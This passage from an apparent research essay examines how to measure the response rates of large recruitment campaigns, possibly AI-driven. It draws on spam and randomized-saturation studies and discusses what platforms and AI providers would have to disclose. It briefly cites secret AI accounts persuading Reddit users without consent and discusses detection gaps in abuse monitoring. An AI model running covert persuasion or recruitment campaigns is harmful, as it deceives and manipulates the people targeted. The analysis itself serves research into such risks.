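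| Purchases attempted or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Emails per purchase or program run | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

Over 26 days, almost 350 million pharmacy emails led to 28 attempted purchases. Nobody paid, because the copied site showed an error at checkout. Mail servers rejected about three quarters of the emails, and in the researchers' test accounts, spam folders caught nearly all of the rest. At Gmail, fewer than one test email in 10,000 reached the inbox. Filtering and indifference mostly explain why so few people tried to buy, but in unknown proportions, because the researchers couldn't tell how many people saw the advertisement.

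The study is more useful for showing what to count than for its rates, which would be a bad forecast for AI recruitment. The emails couldn't answer questions or build trust, and buying pills is very different from running an errand. Kanich and colleagues warn against using their rates in any other setting.

It also shows how easy it is to misread a few campaigns as a curve. Postcard sent about twice as many emails as April Fool but got only 1.4 times as many people to run the program, which looks strongly sublinear. Mail servers accepted the same share of emails in both campaigns, and about 8% of visitors ran the program in both, so the whole difference came from a smaller share of Postcard's accepted emails leading to a website visit. April Fool had a topical pretext and ran for three days around April 1, which could explain the difference without any effect of size. The pharmacy campaign,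 the largest, did far worse than either, but it asked people to spend money.

Each campaign gives only one point on its own curve. The researchers estimated that their relays handled about 1.5% of the network, and they scaled up the pharmacy results to about $7,000 in sales a day. Scaling up is reasonable because their emails were a sample from a campaign already running at full size, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the operators had doubled the campaign. Even the one point is uncertain, because with only 28 attempted purchases, an identical campaign could easily have produced 20 or 40 by chance.

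The pharmacy emails went to about 214 million different addresses, an average of 1.6 emails each. Comparing first and second emails to the same address would have shown whether repeat contacts work less well, but the paper doesn't report this.

The study does show resistance building up against individual senders. Some machines were added to a widely used blacklist after the researchers first saw them receive orders, half of them within 1.5 hours. Most of the mail domains studied let through a smaller share of a machine's emails after it was listed, though Kanich and colleagues note that filters learning to recognise the emails could also explain the fall. Either way, each machine became less useful as it kept sending, but the operators could replace it, as they could a banned account.

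People in the United States received far more of this spam than people anywhere else and had the lowest response rate of any country. That fits the idea that people learn to ignore a heavily spammed channel, but American mail services may have had better filters.

### An experiment with harmless requests

To find the shape of the curve, researchers would need to vary the size of a campaign while keeping everything else the same. They could do this lawfully by asking people for a harmless favour, such as returning a questionnaire to a local library, and randomly varying the share of each community that gets the request.

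Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, analyse this kind of design, which they call *randomized saturation*. Researchers first assign each community a share of members to approach, then randomly choose those members. They approach no one in some communities, which serve as a comparison.

If yield is linear, people who get the request should be equally likely to comply whether the researchers contact 10% of their community or 90%. A lower compliance rate in the heavily contacted communities would mean that yield is sublinear, at least before counting referrals. Researchers can detect a fall by comparing two contact shares, but they need at least three between 0% and 100% to show whether the fall speeds up or levels off.

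The researchers should also track the people they didn't contact, because some may do the favour after hearing about it from a friend. Suppose that in communities with 20% of members contacted, 5% of those contacted and 1% of the others comply, which is 1.8% of all members (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%). In communities with 80% contacted, the rates are 4% and 2%, which is 3.6% of all members. Four times as many contacts then produce twice as many recruits. Counting only the recruits who were contacted would give 1% and 3.2% of all members, a more than threefold increase, and would make the curve look much straighter than it is.

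Researchers could test for warnings by later sending a request to the people who weren't contacted the first time. If these people are less likely to agree in communities where many neighbours got the first request, word has probably spread.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* to study a French programme that helped unemployed graduates find work. To make the comparison fair, they sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned each market a different share of eligible people to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%).

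After eight months, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who weren't offered it. But the people who weren't offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in areas without the programme, a result significant only at the 10% level. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from taking jobs that others would have got. A study that didn't include areas without the programme would have missed this.

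The experiment didn't establish the shape of the effect. Crépon and colleagues couldn't rule out that the harm to others was the same at every share, and they suggest the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

Size would be a problem for a recruitment experiment too. Suppose researchers divide *C* communities of *g* members equally between two shares, *s*₁ and *s*₂. From a formula that Baird and colleagues derive, the standard error of the difference in compliance among the people contacted is

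√{*v*/(*gC*) × [4*gρ* + (1 − *ρ*)(2/*s*₁ + 2/*s*₂)]}

where *v* is the variance of the outcome and *ρ* is how strongly outcomes are correlated within a community. Shares far apart make a trend easier to detect. If outcomes within communities are uncorrelated, the best pair for measuring trends among both contacted and uncontacted people is about 15% and 85%, and the best pair moves further apart as the correlation rises.

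With those shares, communities of 200 people and a correlation of 0.02, detecting a fall in compliance from 5% to 4% would take about 585 communities, or 117,000 people. That sample gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. If only one person in a thousand complied, detecting the same proportional fall would take about 31,000 communities, or more than six million people. A practical experiment therefore needs a favour that many people will do, although people may warn each other less about such a favour than about a suspicious one.

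### What such an experiment would miss

Platforms can run experiments with millions of people. In *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 820 American counties into two groups. Facebook showed advertisements in 75% of postal areas in one group and 25% in the other. The advertisements were short videos in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home over Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020. They reached about 12 million users before Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas.

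People in the more heavily targeted counties cut their travel before the holidays by about one percentage point more than people in the other counties. Across both groups of counties, coronavirus infections were later about 3.5% lower in postal areas with the advertisements than in those without. The reduction was 3.9% in heavily targeted counties and 3.2% in the others, a difference too small to show that density mattered. The experiment tested only two densities, so it couldn't show the shape of the relationship between density and effect. The advertisements had no detectable effect on whether people left home on the holiday itself, so even a campaign that changes behaviour may not produce the exact action requested.

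Breza and colleagues dropped 60 rural counties before Christmas after a few extremely hostile political comments made them worry that the messages might backfire there. Researchers running a recruitment experiment would need to be just as willing to stop. They would also need approval from an ethics board and, where possible, participants' consent. People could agree in advance to receive occasional requests without knowing when or from whom, and learn the details afterwards. The secret AI accounts on Reddit show what can happen when researchers don't get consent. But consent would probably make people more willing to comply and less inclined to warn others, so the results would understate some of the frictions.

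Randomly assigning communities also works only if effects stay within each one. If members of one community warn people in another, the lightly contacted communities will no longer be a valid comparison. A national news story would reach every community at once, and a platform wouldn't ban accounts it had approved for research. The experiment could therefore measure referral, local warnings and exhaustion, but not the full effect of bans or publicity.

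Kanich and colleagues avoided some of these limits by studying a real campaign. They justified this partly on the grounds that the same people would have received the same spam anyway, and that their changes only made it safer. A platform that discovers a recruitment campaign couldn't use this argument to leave it running, because the platform could stop the campaign. It could instead test extra protection. WhatsApp, for example, could introduce a new warning to a random half of its users first and compare how many people in each half did what recruiters asked.

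### What companies would have to publish

Platforms and AI providers already hold much of the missing data, but they mostly publish removal totals and selected cases. Estimating a yield curve would require figures for each campaign, including small ones:

- Platforms would need to report how many approaches a campaign attempted, how many arrived, how many different people received them and how many replied.
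- They would also need to publish how long accounts lasted, alongside the size of the network each belonged to, to show whether larger campaigns lose accounts faster.
- AI providers would need to say how much a campaign had used their models before they noticed it, what gave it away, and whether the operators came back.
- Both would need to give dates for the first user report, the first ban and any public exposure. Without these, nobody could tell whether a fall in replies followed a news story or came before it.

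Neither kind of company usually sees whether a target carried out the request, though banks may see a payment, a job marketplace may record a completed task, and the police may learn of a crime. Someone would have to match these records to the right campaign, ideally within a secure research service that released only grouped results. Researchers would also have to wait for late responses. In the pharmacy spam study, most visits came within a day of the email, but about 10% came between a week and a month later.

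Even complete records would cover only the campaigns that companies detected. If companies detect large campaigns more often than small ones, or unsuccessful ones more often than successful ones, the resulting curve will be wrong. Companies could estimate what they miss by having an independent team run approved, harmless campaigns of different sizes without telling the staff who look for abuse. If those staff caught 20% of the small campaigns and 80% of the large ones, about 15 test campaigns of each size would usually be enough to show the difference.
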